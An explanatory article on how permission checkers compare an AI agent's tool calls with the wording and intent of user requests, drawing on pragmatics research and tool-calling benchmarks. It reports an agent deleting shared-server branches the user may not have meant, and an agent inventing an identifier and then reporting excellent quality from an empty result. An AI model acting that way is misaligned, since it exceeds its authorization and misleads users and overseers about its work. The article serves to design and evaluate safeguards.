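# Checking an AI agent's actions against the literal wording of a request and against the intent behind it

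## What a user says, what they mean and what they permit

An AI agent carries out requests by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Requests are usually short and leave the agent to work out the details. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the permission checker in the company's coding agent, reports an incident in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separately named line of work in a software project, which lets people change the code without disturbing one another. Copies of it may sit on the user's own machine, on a server the team shares, or on both. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to select some of them and issued a command to delete the matches. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

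Each action of this kind is a tool call, which consists of a named operation and its arguments, the values it works on. Here the operation was deletion and the arguments were branch names. The user had not typed "delete" or the name of any branch. A checker is a program or model, separate from the agent, that receives a tool call before it runs and allows or blocks it. To decide, it has to compare the call with a standard. The user's sentence is the obvious candidate, but someone who asks whether the agent was supposed to do that could have any of four standards in mind.

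### Wording, intent, goal and authorization

The *literal wording* of a request is what its words ordinarily mean. "Clean up old branches" doesn't specify a location, so read literally it includes the server's branches too. The *intent* is what the user meant the agent to do, such as deleting a dozen finished branches from a laptop. The *wider goal* is the result the user hopes the request will help bring about, such as a branch list short enough to read. *Authorization* is the user's permission for an action, and its *scope* is the set of objects and operations the permission covers.

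Usually the four agree and nobody needs the distinction. But any one of them can part company with the other three.

A user who writes "nuke the build cache" means, wants and permits the deletion of some temporary files, even though the literal wording describes something more violent.

Intent can be narrower than the request's wording, the user's goal and the permission the user has given. Suppose the programmer had earlier allowed the agent to delete any finished branch, on the laptop or on the server. Deleting the server's copies would then fit the wording, serve the goal and stay within the permission, but it would still not be what the programmer meant this time.

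A user's wider goal differs from what they ask for when they are mistaken about how to reach it. For example, a website's owner might ask the agent to restart the server when the site is down because the disk is full. The owner said, meant and permitted a restart, but it will not bring the site back. Deleting files to free space might, but the owner has not permitted that.

An action can match the user's words, intent and purpose and still be unauthorized. For example, a user tells the agent at the start of the day that no message goes out without their approval, and at noon writes "send Maria the draft". Sending the draft would match all three, but the agent lacks permission until the user has approved the text.

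A checker exists to enforce what the user permits. Anthropic instructs its own checker that the user must have authorized an action, and that a connection with the user's goal is not enough. But users seldom state their permissions explicitly. They usually permit an action by asking for it, so anyone who wants to know what a user has authorized has to start with what the user meant.

### From what is said to what is meant

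Most later work on that step starts from Grice's lecture *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Grice ties what a speaker *says* closely to the conventional meaning of the words, and uses the term *implicature* for what the speaker conveys beyond that. Even working out what was said takes some context. To know what someone has said with "He is in the grip of a vice", a hearer must know who "he" is, when the speaker said it, and whether the vice is a bad habit or a tool. Likewise, to interpret "old branches", an agent must know which project the user means, what date to count from, and whether "old" means untouched for months or already merged into the main code.

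To work out the rest, Grice argues, hearers assume that speakers are cooperating. Speakers generally contribute what the shared purpose of the exchange requires at that point. He calls this the Cooperative Principle and spells it out in maxims under four headings: give as much information as the purpose needs and no more (Quantity), say only what you believe and have evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear (Manner). In his simplest example, a driver beside a stalled car tells a passer-by, "I am out of petrol", and the passer-by answers, "There is a garage round the corner." The passer-by does not say that the garage is open, but the remark would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought it was, or might be. The passer-by knows that the driver can see this and does nothing to prevent that conclusion. So the driver can infer that, as far as the passer-by knows, the garage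 is open and selling petrol.

Grice lists what a hearer draws on in such reasoning: the conventional meaning of the words and what they refer to, the Cooperative Principle and its maxims, the context, other background knowledge, and the fact that both parties have all of this and know or assume that they do. He states the maxims as if people talked only to exchange information, but adds that they need widening to cover directing other people's actions. His own examples already include actions, such as someone mending a car who needs four screws and expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. He also notes that two people mending a car share an immediate aim, but their ultimate aims may conflict because each may want to drive off and leave the other behind. A helper can therefore cooperate fully on a request without sharing the wider goal.

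The same words and maxims support two readings of the request about the branches, depending on the background. Deleting from the server affects colleagues, so a user who wanted that would have mentioned it, which implies that the user meant the laptop. But in a team that routinely clears merged branches off the server, the user could count on that routine and would have mentioned a *restriction* to the laptop. A programmer can assume that a colleague of three years knows the team's habits, but this is a poor assumption about an agent that opened the project a minute ago. According to Grice, when several suppositions would each make sense of a remark, the speaker has implicated an open-ended "this or that or that", without picking out any one of them.

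He also observes that speakers can cancel implicatures of the more general kind by adding a clause. For example, "Clean up old branches, including the ones on the server" is not contradictory. If the shorter request, "Clean up old branches", did convey "only on my machine", that limit was not part of its literal meaning, and an agent could not find it from those four words alone.

### Why a question can be a request

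What a speaker says and what they mean can also be different kinds of act, such as a statement and a request. John Searle writes in *Indirect speech acts* (1979) that in the simplest cases a speaker means exactly what the sentence says, but in others the speaker also means something more. For example, someone who says "I want you to do it" is stating a wish, but uses that statement primarily to make a request.

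The question "Can you close the window?" works the same way. Taken literally, it is about ability. *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (Clark, 1979) sets out the explanation that Searle and others developed. In their account, English speakers can by convention request an act by asking whether the hearer can do it, and the convention is rational because a request makes little sense unless the hearer can comply. When the hearer is sitting beside the window, both people already know the answer, so the literal question would be pointless. Grice's assumption of relevance rules out a pointless question, so the hearer takes it as a request.

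Clark tested how people interpret such sentences by having a caller telephone local shops to find out when they closed, using five wordings with 30 shops each. When the caller asked "Could you tell me what time you close tonight?", no merchant answered the literal question, and nearly all just gave the time. The caller asked other merchants "Do you close before seven tonight?", a less conventional way to request the same information. Of these merchants, 70% answered yes or no. Most of those who did also gave the closing time, but 13% of all the merchants asked this question said only yes or no. It also matters for agents that 14% of merchants asked the caller to repeat or clarify the less conventional question, or repeated part of it to themselves before replying, while none did so with the conventional one.

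Now suppose a user pastes an error message and types "can we fix this?" On Grice's reasoning the answer turns on whether the question is worth asking. If the error is an obvious typing slip, it is not, and the user is asking for the repair. If the fault lies in software that another company maintains, the user may well want to know, and need not be asking for anything else. Searle's account pulls weakly towards a request, because the sentence resembles "can you". The resemblance is imperfect, though. "We" blurs who is to act and "this" blurs what they are to do, and Clark argues that hearers are less sure of a request when the sentence leaves such things implicit. (His first experiment cannot separate that effect from the pull of the conventional phrase.)

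A question can also have a third reading, as both a real question and a conditional request. Clark interprets "Can you tell me the square root of 10?", put to someone reading a newspaper, as asking whether the person can answer and requesting the answer if they can. "Can we fix this?" may similarly mean "find out whether it is fixable and, if it is, fix it".

Anthropic's checker takes the cautious option and treats the sentence as a question, not an order. Caution matters more here than in the shops because an agent that rewrites code for someone who wanted only an opinion has altered their work, while a merchant who gives the closing time to someone who wanted only a yes has wasted a second or two. The drawback is that users who did mean the sentence as an order have to ask again.

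### The two errors of a checker

Any fixed policy on such sentences will be wrong for some users, and two rates measure its errors. The *miss rate* is the share of unauthorized actions that a checker allows, and the *false-block rate* is the share of authorized actions that it blocks. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 tool calls, 950 that the user has authorized and 50 that the user has not, and the checker has a strict and a lenient setting.

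| Setting | Unauthorized calls allowed, of 50 | Miss rate | Authorized calls blocked, of 950 | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 | 10% | 95 | 10% |
| Lenient | 15 | 30% | 19 | 2% |

The two rates have different denominators, so equal percentages can mean very different counts. On the strict setting, both rates are 10%, but the checker stops 45 calls correctly and 95 wrongly, so about two in three interruptions are mistakes. On the lenient setting, it interrupts far less often but lets through three times as many unauthorized actions.

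A checker has to trade misses against false blocks because some cases look alike. Two users may type the same four words, and the agent may propose the same deletion for each, though only one of them has permitted it. A checker that has only the words and the tool call must treat both cases alike, so it either allows the deletion that wasn't permitted or blocks the one that was. Changing its threshold changes which error it makes but doesn't help it tell the cases apart. A checker that allows everything has a false-block rate of zero and a miss rate of 100%, and one that blocks everything has the reverse. To lower both rates together, a checker needs more information, such as the team's habits or a reply from the user, or it has to make better use of the information it already has.

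### Three ways in which words and intent part

The value of further information to a checker depends on why the user's words don't match their intent. Suppose the user wants the agent to delete a branch called "login-fix".

In a *paraphrase*, the user describes the right thing in other words, as in "get rid of the branch where we repaired the sign-in page". The request shares almost no wording with the tool call, which contains a delete operation and the name "login-fix". But the description fits only that branch, and a colleague would act on it without hesitation.

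An *underspecified request* leaves open something the agent must settle before acting. "Delete the old branch" is underspecified if the project has three old branches. The user may want to delete only "login-fix", but "the old branch" describes all three equally well.

*Misnaming* means using a name or description that does not fit the thing the user has in mind. For example, a user types "delete login-test" but means a different branch. If no branch is called login-test, the agent has a sign that something is wrong. If a branch with that name exists, the request is clear and complete, but following it would delete the wrong branch.

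A single request can combine these. "Clean up old branches" paraphrases deletion and also leaves open where and how old.

Underspecification itself covers two rather different situations, because the user may have made up their mind and expressed it badly, or may not have made up their mind. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, gives them separate places among eleven mechanisms of misunderstanding, which he assembled from nine fields of research. (Taking a request for a question, the risk with "can we fix this?", is a third mechanism, Illocutionary Force Mismatch.)

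In *Encoding Ambiguity*, the speaker knows what they mean, but the wording permits another reading and the hearer takes that one. Abbaschian's example is the 1977 collision at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. In fog, a captain radioed that his aircraft was now at takeoff, meaning that it had begun its takeoff run. The controller thought the aircraft was waiting at the takeoff position. A different sentence would have conveyed what the captain meant.

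In *Intent Underspecification*, the speaker cannot yet say what they want. For example, a manager asks a colleague to look into the Henderson account before Friday, and the colleague writes a risk analysis. The manager says this is not what they needed, but cannot say what they did need. Over two more exchanges, the request changes to a call to the client and then to a short summary for a meeting. The test in Abbaschian's coding manual is whether the speaker had a formed intention when they spoke.

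He also states the difference in terms of probability. Words *x* are ambiguous when a speaker could have used them for either of two meanings, so that *p*(*x* | *m*₁) and *p*(*x* | *m*₂) are both above zero. An unsettled intention is uncertainty about the meaning *M* itself, before the speaker has chosen any words. One possible measure of this uncertainty is the entropy of *M* given the speaker's goal, knowledge and situation, which is one bit for a manager torn equally between two tasks and zero for a manager who has decided, however clumsy the request.

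Abbaschian invented the Henderson case and fitted no data to the model, so the taxonomy draws a distinction but doesn't estimate how often users are in either position. The test is also hard to apply at the moment of the request, when it would help most, because it relies largely on how the speaker behaves afterwards. A user who has decided and one who has not may send the agent the same words.

The difference still affects what an agent can infer. If the programmer had only the laptop in mind, the question of which branches to delete has a right answer, which the agent might infer and the programmer could give if asked. If the programmer had not thought about the server, they had not yet formed an intention about the team's branches, so the agent cannot infer permission to delete them.

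## How a check against the literal wording works

The most direct way to hold an agent to a user's words is to search those words for each part of its tool call. A *lexical grounding check* does this. It passes an action only if the operation or the arguments trace back to something the user wrote. Suppose that on Saturday 5 December 2026 a user types "Move my Thursday call with Dana to 3 pm". The agent searches the calendar, finds a call with Dana on Thursday from 11:00 to 11:30, and proposes an operation named "update_event" with four arguments:

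- event identifier: evt_7f3k
- attendee's address: dana@northpier.example
- start: 2026-12-10T15:00
- duration in minutes: 30

The user would approve this at a glance, but none of the four values appears in the user's sentence in the same form, so the outcome depends on how the checker searches for them. The procedure has four steps.

1. Split the tool call into its operation and its arguments.
2. Normalize each value, which means putting the value and the user's words into a common form. At a minimum the checker ignores capital letters. A more ambitious one turns "3 pm" into 15:00.
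3. Look for each value in the permitted sources. The narrowest choice is the current request alone. Wider choices add the user's earlier messages, the results of earlier tool calls, or the rules that govern the agent's work.
4. Decide. If the checker finds every value, the call runs. If a value is missing, the checker can block the call, return it to the agent with a reason, or ask the user.

A checker usually handles the operation separately, because people rarely type names like "update_event". *RGFC* (Garimella, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models call tools, checks only that the operation is on the list of tools the model was offered. To compare an operation with the request, a designer would need either a table that pairs verbs such as "move" and "reschedule" with "update_event", or a different kind of checker, a model that reads the whole request and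 judges what it permits.

### Rules for matching a value

Garimella and colleagues wrote their rules to score models, not to stop actions, but the rules are explicit enough for a program to apply before a call runs. Their evaluator works through a call in three stages and halts at the first failure. The operation must be on the tool list. The arguments must fit the tool's specification, with every required one present and no extras. Each value must then have support in the user's request, which the formulas call Q. This last stage is the lexical grounding check, and its test depends on the type of value:

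- A string must occur in Q as a whole word or phrase, ignoring capitals. So "dana" matches "Dana", but "art" does not match "party".
- A number must equal a number in Q. There is no credit for coming close.
- A list matches only if every element matches individually.

From these tests the evaluator computes the share of arguments with an exact match:

AVEM = (number of values with an exact match in Q) / (number of arguments)

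Strings without an exact match get a score for partial overlap. PartialRatio runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely a value resembles the most similar stretch of the request. The overlap score is its average over the set S of unmatched strings:

QSLO = (1/|S|) × Σ PartialRatio(v, Q) / 100

Neither figure decides whether the call passes. For that, the evaluator assigns each value *v* a penalty *h*:

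- *h* = 0 if *v* has an exact match
- *h* = 1 − PartialRatio(v, Q)/1000 if *v* is a string without one
- *h* = 1 if *v* is a number without one and Q contains at least one number
- no penalty in any other case, because the evaluator leaves the value out

The call passes only if the penalties add up to zero. Take the request "Book a table for 4 at Luigi's" and a call with the restaurant "Luigi's", a party of 4 and the city "Rome". Two values out of three match, so AVEM is 2/3. "Rome" has no support, its penalty is above zero, and the call fails. A single unmatched string is enough to fail a call, however closely it resembles the user's words. (The 1,000 may be a misprint, since the overlap formula divides the same score by 100. The difference matters. With 100, the value "art" would get a penalty of zero in a request about a party and pass, although it had failed the whole-word test.)

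The exclusions are meant for values that the evaluator can't judge from the request. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants a new password and asks, "Can you generate a random one for me?" The reference answer sets the length to 12. The request contains no number, so the evaluator doesn't check the 12, and it would not have checked a length of 3 either. If the user had asked for "2 new passwords", the evaluator would have checked the 12 and failed it.

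Garimella and colleagues also say they exclude a stock ticker symbol that a model infers from a company's name, but their printed criterion includes every string. A symbol such as AAPL in answer to a question about Apple would therefore fail unless the program contains an exception that the formula omits. The criterion also sums over only strings and numbers, so a list with an unsupported element lowers AVEM but cannot by itself fail the call.

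The experiment ran six small language models on three collections of tool-calling tasks. On the first attempt, the average pass rates for the grounding stage were 50%, 53% and 61% in the three collections, counting only calls that reached that stage. These rates describe the models more than the check, because an unsupported value counts against the model whether it invented the value or paraphrased the user. They can't be used to calculate the check's miss rate or false-block rate.

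The retry results are more informative for anyone who wants to use such rules as a checker. In one version of the experiment, a model whose call failed received only the word "No" and could revise up to 15 times. The average grounding score rose from 0.57 to 0.76. Agreement with the reference answers, measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, rose only from 0.51 to 0.54, and the retries used roughly ten times as many tokens. In another version, telling the model which requirement the call had violated, rather than only which stage had failed, raised the overall pass rate by 2 to 11 percentage points, but agreement with the reference answers fell slightly in all three collections. If a checker keeps returning calls to an agent until one passes, some of the calls that finally pass are therefore likely to be wrong.

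The paper's main result is about the length of the tool list. In one collection, the share of calls that passed all three stages fell from 63% with at most 50 tools to 9% with 100 or more. That drop is weak evidence about grounding because the prompts with long lists in two of the collections were all exactly 8,192 tokens long. This suggests that a length limit cut them off and left some tools out of the models' input.

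### Which sources count

A check that matches a call only against the request would block almost any call that uses an identifier, because users don't know identifiers such as their calendar's internal codes. Designers therefore let the check match against other sources too, but they disagree about how many.

*CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict version of this check to produce training data for agents in settings such as retail and airline service. A language model judges each step that an agent took and, among other things, flags invented arguments in tool calls. Each value must appear verbatim in the conversation so far (including tool results), the service's rules or the tool descriptions. The judge must not infer anything or accept a typical default, however obvious, and must flag a value when in doubt. It also flags missing arguments and placeholders such as "N/A".

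Even this rule can be lax, because a tool's description often lists every value the tool accepts. In an example from another prompt in the same paper, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco and the agent requests the temperature in Fahrenheit, having inferred the unit from the location. The user never mentioned a unit, but the tool's description lists "fahrenheit" and "celsius" as the two options, so a verbatim search would find either one. The judge's instructions are also inconsistent. They list tool descriptions as a permitted source, but then define a value as invented unless it can be traced to a user message or a tool result.

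Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026), in *EVA-Bench*, a test of agents that talk to customers by phone, use a more permissive rule. Their judge, also a language model, reads a finished conversation and looks for fabricated arguments. Besides the user's statements and earlier tool results, it accepts:

- simple arithmetic on earlier results, such as the sum of several charges
- conversions of format and defaults that are standard for the tool
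- unambiguous mappings, such as "Chicago O'Hare" to the airport code ORD
- benefits to which the service's policy entitles this user
- a category that the user's stated intent clearly supports
- alternative spellings of a name after a lookup has failed, such as "v" for "z"

A value still counts as fabricated if it comes from another part of the conversation, where it meant something else. A value with no source also counts as fabricated, even if the call happens to return the right result.

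If a customer returns two items at $40 and $25, the agent may need to enter a refund of $65. The strict rule flags 65 unless somebody has already stated the total, while the permissive rule accepts it. Each such exception lowers the false-block rate on honest requests but also makes it easier for an invented value to pass the check. The "standard default" exception is the most open to dispute. If an agent set Dana's call to 30 minutes without ever looking at the calendar, the strict rule would flag the length. The permissive rule would accept it only if the judge considered 30 minutes standard for that calendar.

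A short program can do a verbatim search and will give the same answer every time, though Saeidi and colleagues leave theirs to a language model, which may not follow the rule exactly. Exceptions require judgment, such as deciding whether a category fits what a caller said. On 137 conversations labelled for testing, the judge that Bogavelli and colleagues chose gave the right overall rating 84% of the time. That rating covers five faults, of which fabricated arguments are only one, so the figure is a rough guide to how well the judge applies this rule.

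The scheme also treats a fabricated value as a minor fault if it appears in a call that only reads data, such as a search, and does no harm. It treats the same value as a major fault in a call that creates, changes or cancels something, whether or not the call succeeds. A checker could likewise allow an unsupported value in a search but require a source for it before the agent edits a record.

### Recording where a value came from

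A verbatim search can establish that a value occurs somewhere, but not that the agent took it from there. The number 30 might occur in a calendar as a duration, a room number and a day of the month. *Provenance labels* remove this uncertainty by recording the specific place each argument's value came from.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAP*, define five labels:

| Label | Where the value came from |
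|---|---|
| Initial state | The data the environment held at the start |
| Previous output | A particular field in the result of a particular earlier call |
| New user value | Something the user supplies in the current turn |
| Earlier user message | Something the user supplied in a previous turn |
| Fallback | A substitute, after the declared source proved unusable |

The system must declare a source for each value before committing to it, and if the source is in earlier material, the system confirms that the source exists. When it uses a fallback, it records the original source so that anyone reviewing the call can see the substitution. Tian and colleagues also measure the distance between where a value enters the conversation and where it is used. A value that enters in turn 1 and becomes an argument in turn 3 has a chain length of 2.

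The labels were built to generate training conversations, where the software sets the tool calls first and then writes user messages that mention the right values. With a live agent, the user's words come first. The agent may misreport its sources, so the checker has to look up each one it declares.

*Prefix Executability* (2026), a study of agents that plan several steps ahead, applies similar tracing before any step runs. Its verifier requires each value to come from the prompt, a summary of the initial state or an earlier step in the plan. It rejects any step that relies on a later step's result or on an outdated value. Verbatim search often misses outdated values because they still appear in the record where the agent found them.

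A provenance check can also handle values that the agent has to compute. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example request "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account". If the balance is $400, the right payment is $100, which appears in neither the request nor Citi's reply. Under the paper's scheme, Chase's server uses the request to derive a formula for the expected payment, the Citi balance divided by four. The balance arrives in a signed "envelope" that records which server produced it and by what operation. Chase's server can then accept a payment of $100 and refuse one of $101.

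Sharma and colleagues tested the scheme on 100 ordinary tasks, and it accepted all of them without asking the user for extra approval. But a language model must first translate the request into the formula, and the researchers assume that the request is unambiguous, although ambiguity is a large part of the difficulty with short requests.

### The call with Dana under each rule

The agent's calendar search returned a record with the identifier evt_7f3k, Dana's address, a start time of 2026-12-10T11:00 and a duration of 30 minutes. The table shows which values in the proposed call each rule accepts. The verbatim rule appears twice because the choice of sources greatly changes which values it accepts.

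| Value in the call | Verbatim, request only | Verbatim, request and calendar record | Normalizing, request only | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| evt_7f3k | No | Yes | No | Yes, from the record |
| dana@northpier.example | No | Yes | No | Yes, from the record |
| 2026-12-10T15:00 | No | No | Yes | Yes, date from the record and time from "3 pm" |
| 30 | No | Yes | No | Yes, from the record |

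A verbatim search finds none of the call's values in the request, which contains "Dana" but not her address. Under the number rule in *RGFC*, the duration fails because the request contains a 3 and the call contains a 30. If the user had typed "three o'clock", the request would have contained no numeral, and the evaluator would presumably not have checked the 30.

If the verbatim rule can also check values against the calendar record, it now accepts the three values that the user never mentioned but rejects the new start time, which is the only thing the user asked to change. This happens because the record contains the meeting's existing details. The rule would also accept a call that "moved" the meeting to 11:00, its existing start time.

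The normalizing rule, by contrast, accepts the start time after converting "3 pm" to 15:00 and "Thursday" to 10 December, which requires today's date and the user's time zone. It also assumes that the new time falls on the same day as the existing call, because "Thursday" in the request describes only the existing call and the user left the new day unstated. The other three values have no counterpart in the request, so reformatting cannot match them.

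The provenance rule accepts all four, provided its designer allows calendar records as a source and allows the time to be converted. Unlike the other rules, it can also require that the identifier, address and duration all come from one event, and that this event fit both "Thursday" and "Dana". Suppose the search had also returned a Thursday call with Omar. The verbatim rule would accept Omar's event identifier as readily as Dana's, because both would be in the search results, but the provenance rule's extra condition would exclude Omar's.

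If the agent had skipped the search and made up an identifier such as "dana-thu-call", every rule in the table would have rejected it.

### Catching invented values

Language models invent such identifiers easily, and the consequences can be hard to spot. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes an agent for analysing factory data that received the request "Show me non-conformance trends for the bonding station", where a non-conformance is a recorded defect. The agent queried the database for a station called BOND-1, but the factory's code for the bonding station was S4 and no BOND-1 existed, so the database returned nothing. The agent treated the empty result as an absence of defects and reported excellent quality, although the bonding station had the worst record on the line that week.

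To find out how often this happens, Chethan, who works at Siemens, simulated five manufacturers and a warehouse. The agent had 12 analysis tools, and each of the six businesses had one question per tool, so answering them all once took 72 tool calls. The questions used everyday names such as "bonding station", never the codes. One model, Qwen3-32B, set to always choose the most likely output, answered every question twice, once when it could write any text as an identifier and once when it had to choose from the valid identifiers listed in the tool's specification.

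With free text, the model fabricated 31 of the 72 identifiers (43%), but with the list it fabricated none. The free-text rate ranged from 33% in the warehouse to 50% in the pharmaceutical and food businesses. Most of the fabricated identifiers looked plausible, such as TABLET-PRESS-1 for a station that compresses tablets.

The paper is unclear about the outcomes of the other free-text calls. It counts 14 as correct, although three of those used an identifier that was right for a different business. Its table lists another 27 as valid queries that returned nothing, but according to its text, 27 of the 31 *fabricated* identifiers returned nothing. These accounts cannot both be right, and if the text is correct, 27 calls are unexplained.

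The zero follows from the design, since the system rejects any identifier that is not on the list before the query runs. The list also came with information about how stations, defects and regulations relate to one another, and the experiment did not test that information separately. Chethan expects that a bare list would have removed most of the fabrications. The experiment did not compare the list with simpler remedies, such as showing the model a few valid examples. The author also warns against generalizing the 43%, which comes from one model working on simulated data. Stronger models may well invent less. The experiment does show that a capable model, given ordinary questions and no list, can fabricate identifiers often enough to matter.

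A lexical grounding check and a list of valid values make different errors. A lexical grounding check that searched the request for the exact value would have stopped BOND-1, but it would also have stopped the correct answer, S4, because the user had typed only "bonding station". The list accepts S4, but it also accepts S3, which is the riveting station in the simulated aerospace plant. If the agent first looked up "bonding station" and received S4, a provenance rule could accept S4 and reject both BOND-1 and S3.

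In software work, the environment can serve as the list. Before a coding agent's tool call runs, the system in *StateMirror* (2026) checks whether the files, tests and line numbers in it exist. In one case, an agent passed the number 100 to a search command that treated it as a file name, and the system found that no such file existed. This kind of check can also catch an error in the request. If a user asks for a test that has been deleted, the test's name appears in the request, and only checking the project will reveal that the test is gone. However, the check does not stop an agent from opening an existing file that the user never mentioned.

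## Paraphrase and misleading overlap of words

A user types "get rid of the test logs", and the agent proposes to delete the folder that holds them. A lexical grounding check that looks for the word "delete" blocks the call. Another user types "delete the test logs but not the audit logs", and the agent proposes to delete the audit logs. The check allows this call because "delete" and "audit logs" both occur in the request.

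The first request is a paraphrase, so blocking the call is a false block. In the second case, the call and the request use the same words but conflict in meaning, so allowing the call is a miss.

### How seldom people choose the same word

Paraphrase was already a problem for early computer systems, whose users had to know the right command to type. *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (Furnas, Landauer and colleagues, 1987) measured how often two people spontaneously choose the same word for the same thing. In five domains, the probability ranged from 0.07 to 0.18.

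The same researchers had explained their method in an earlier paper, in the Bell System Technical Journal's *Human Factors and Behavioral Science* (1983). It draws on four groups of people:

- 48 secretarial and high school students, who told an imaginary typist how to correct a marked-up text
- 337 university students, who described 50 common things, such as a calculator or a robin, so that somebody else could guess them
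- 30 homemakers, who sorted items for sale into categories
- 24 cooks, from novices to cookery teachers, who chose index words for 188 recipes

The researchers reduced each answer to a single word or short phrase, such as the main verb of an editing instruction. If *p*ᵢ is the share of people who use word *i* for a thing, the probability that two people picked at random agree is

*r* = Σ *p*ᵢ²

Suppose half of all users say "delete", 30% say "remove" and 20% say "erase". Then *r* = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. The square of the most popular word's share is one of the terms in this sum, so no word's share can exceed √*r*, which is 0.62 here. A designer can therefore estimate this upper limit by counting how often pairs of users agree, without recording which words they used.

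The table gives the agreement in each domain and the share of people that the best one or three words would cover. The lower figure in each range comes from using half of the answers to choose the words and the other half to test them, and the higher figure comes from using the same answers for both.

| Domain | Two people agree | Best single word | Best three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing, 5 operations | 0.07 | 0.15–0.16 | 0.37–0.38 |
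| Editing, 25 kinds of correction | 0.11 | 0.19–0.22 | 0.42–0.49 |
| Common things | 0.12 | 0.26–0.28 | 0.42–0.48 |
| Items for sale | 0.14 | 0.26–0.34 | 0.45–0.59 |
| Recipes | 0.18 | 0.31–0.36 | 0.58–0.67 |

Longer lists of synonyms improve the chance of a match, but slowly. *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996) reports that the 1987 study found only about an 80% chance of a match even with 20 synonyms for a command.

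A rule that permits a deletion only if the user has typed "delete" would block between 82% and 93% of honest requests if one designer picked the word and users chose theirs as these people did. Expertise doesn't solve the problem. When expert cooks wrote index words for other experts, they agreed 11% of the time, while novices writing for novices agreed 32% of the time. Users also vary their own wording. Each kind of correction appeared twice in the editing study, and the same student used the same verb both times in only 34% of cases, so the rule may well allow a user's request one day and block a request for the same thing the next.

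These percentages shouldn't be applied to present-day agents. In the editing study, people most often used "omit" for a deletion and hardly ever wrote "delete", a word people have since learned from decades of using software. The rule would also work better for arguments than for verbs, because users can copy a file's name from the screen. But designers probably still overestimate how obvious their own words are, since each person thinks of only a few of the possible ones.

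Human readers handle this variety much better. Another 25 people read the students' full descriptions of common things and guessed the right thing about 80% of the time, even though two descriptions of the same thing began with the same content word only 12% of the time. The full descriptions contained enough information, but matching on one word ignored most of it.

### The same words with another meaning

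The editing study also found the opposite error. Students used "change" for all five operations: 60 times for replacing text, 41 for transposing it, 30 each for inserting and moving it, and 22 for deleting it. A system that took "change" to mean "replace" would have been correct about a third of the time. Across the 25 kinds of correction, two uses of the same word referred to the same kind only 15% of the time.

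In the audit logs example, each word has its usual meaning, and the problem comes from the sentence as a whole. Suppose the proposed call has the operation "delete" and the argument "audit logs". The matching rule in *RGFC* treats the argument as an exact match and gives it no penalty. A provenance label doesn't help either, because the value did come from the user's message. Both checks establish that the user mentioned the audit logs, without accounting for what the user said about them.

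Other ordinary sentences cause the same error:

- "Replace the staging settings with the production ones" contains both names that a call needs to overwrite production with staging.
- "If the backup has finished, delete the old logs" contains every word of a deletion that the user has not permitted if the backup failed.
- "Did you delete the audit logs?" is a question about the past.

Language models have made this mistake too. In *PAWS* (2019), Zhang, Baldridge and He collected pairs of sentences that share most of their words. Some pairs have the same meaning and others don't, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Leading models of the time, trained on earlier collections of paraphrases, scored below 40%. Adding *PAWS* examples to their training raised that to 85%. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built the HANS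 dataset to test whether a model can tell when one sentence follows from another. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept", for example, although it contains those words in that order. Models that did well on the standard test did very poorly on such cases, because they had learned to treat shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other. The models in both studies are far weaker than today's, so the results are a warning about what training can reward, but weak evidence of how often a current model would err.

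A designer could add a rule that anything after "but not" is off limits. This rule has the same vocabulary problem, because users also write "except", "keep", "leave alone" and "apart from". A negative word also doesn't always exclude something, since "don't forget to delete the audit logs" permits the deletion.

### From exact matching to judging equivalence

Paraphrased arguments make tool-calling models harder to test. A benchmark usually pairs each request with a correct reference call. If the reference has "New York" and the model writes "NYC", an exact comparison marks the model wrong, although a flight search would probably return the same flights. Whether two values are equivalent depends on the tool. On a tax form, "New York" may mean the state, and "NYC" would then be an error.

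*R2IF* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still uses exact comparison when training models to call tools, giving the reward for a correct call only if it equals the reference. In its example, another request for the weather in San Francisco, the correct call includes "CA" and "fahrenheit", which the model has to supply itself. This call would get full marks for matching the reference but fail a verbatim search of the request, so a high score on such a benchmark doesn't mean that the calls would pass a lexical grounding check.

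*Phare* (2025), a set of safety tests for language models, has separate tests for values that the user states and values that the model must convert, such as pounds to kilograms or places to postal codes. A program can reproduce the weight conversion with arithmetic, but it needs a table of places for the postal codes.

*CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina et al., 2025) relaxes the comparison for text. The benchmark has 109 conversations in which human annotators played both the user and the agent. A scoring model rates how well each text value agrees with the reference and can give partial credit, while numbers and other values must match exactly. A live checker has to allow or block the call, so it couldn't use partial credit unless someone chose the score at which a value passes.

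The same paper comes close to measuring how often a strict wording rule rejects good values. In a separate analysis, Alkhouli and colleagues used a language model to look for invented arguments. They instructed it that every value must be "EXPLICITLY mentioned" in the conversation, and that an airport code nobody had mentioned counted as invented. (*EVA-Bench* accepts that kind of mapping if it is unambiguous.) When they ran this judge on the annotators' reference calls, it passed only 83.1% of the values, so it flagged about one in six values that a person had entered as correct. Some of these may be the judge's mistakes or the annotators'. Calls with more arguments would fail more often. If each value passed independently with that probability, a call with three arguments would pass 57% of the time.

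Xu, Julius and colleagues (2026), in *PluginEval*, go further and let a language model decide equivalence. Their benchmark has 3,000 requests in Chinese. The judge proceeds in three stages:

1. It compares the names of the tools, which must match exactly.
2. It sets aside any pair of calls in which either side has no arguments.
3. It decides whether the remaining arguments mean the same as those in the reference, given the request.

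The judge accepts aliases, differences of format and equivalent ways of writing a number. It is stricter about dates and does not treat a range of days as equivalent to a single day. It may use the request to interpret a value, but it may not add requirements to the reference or overrule it.

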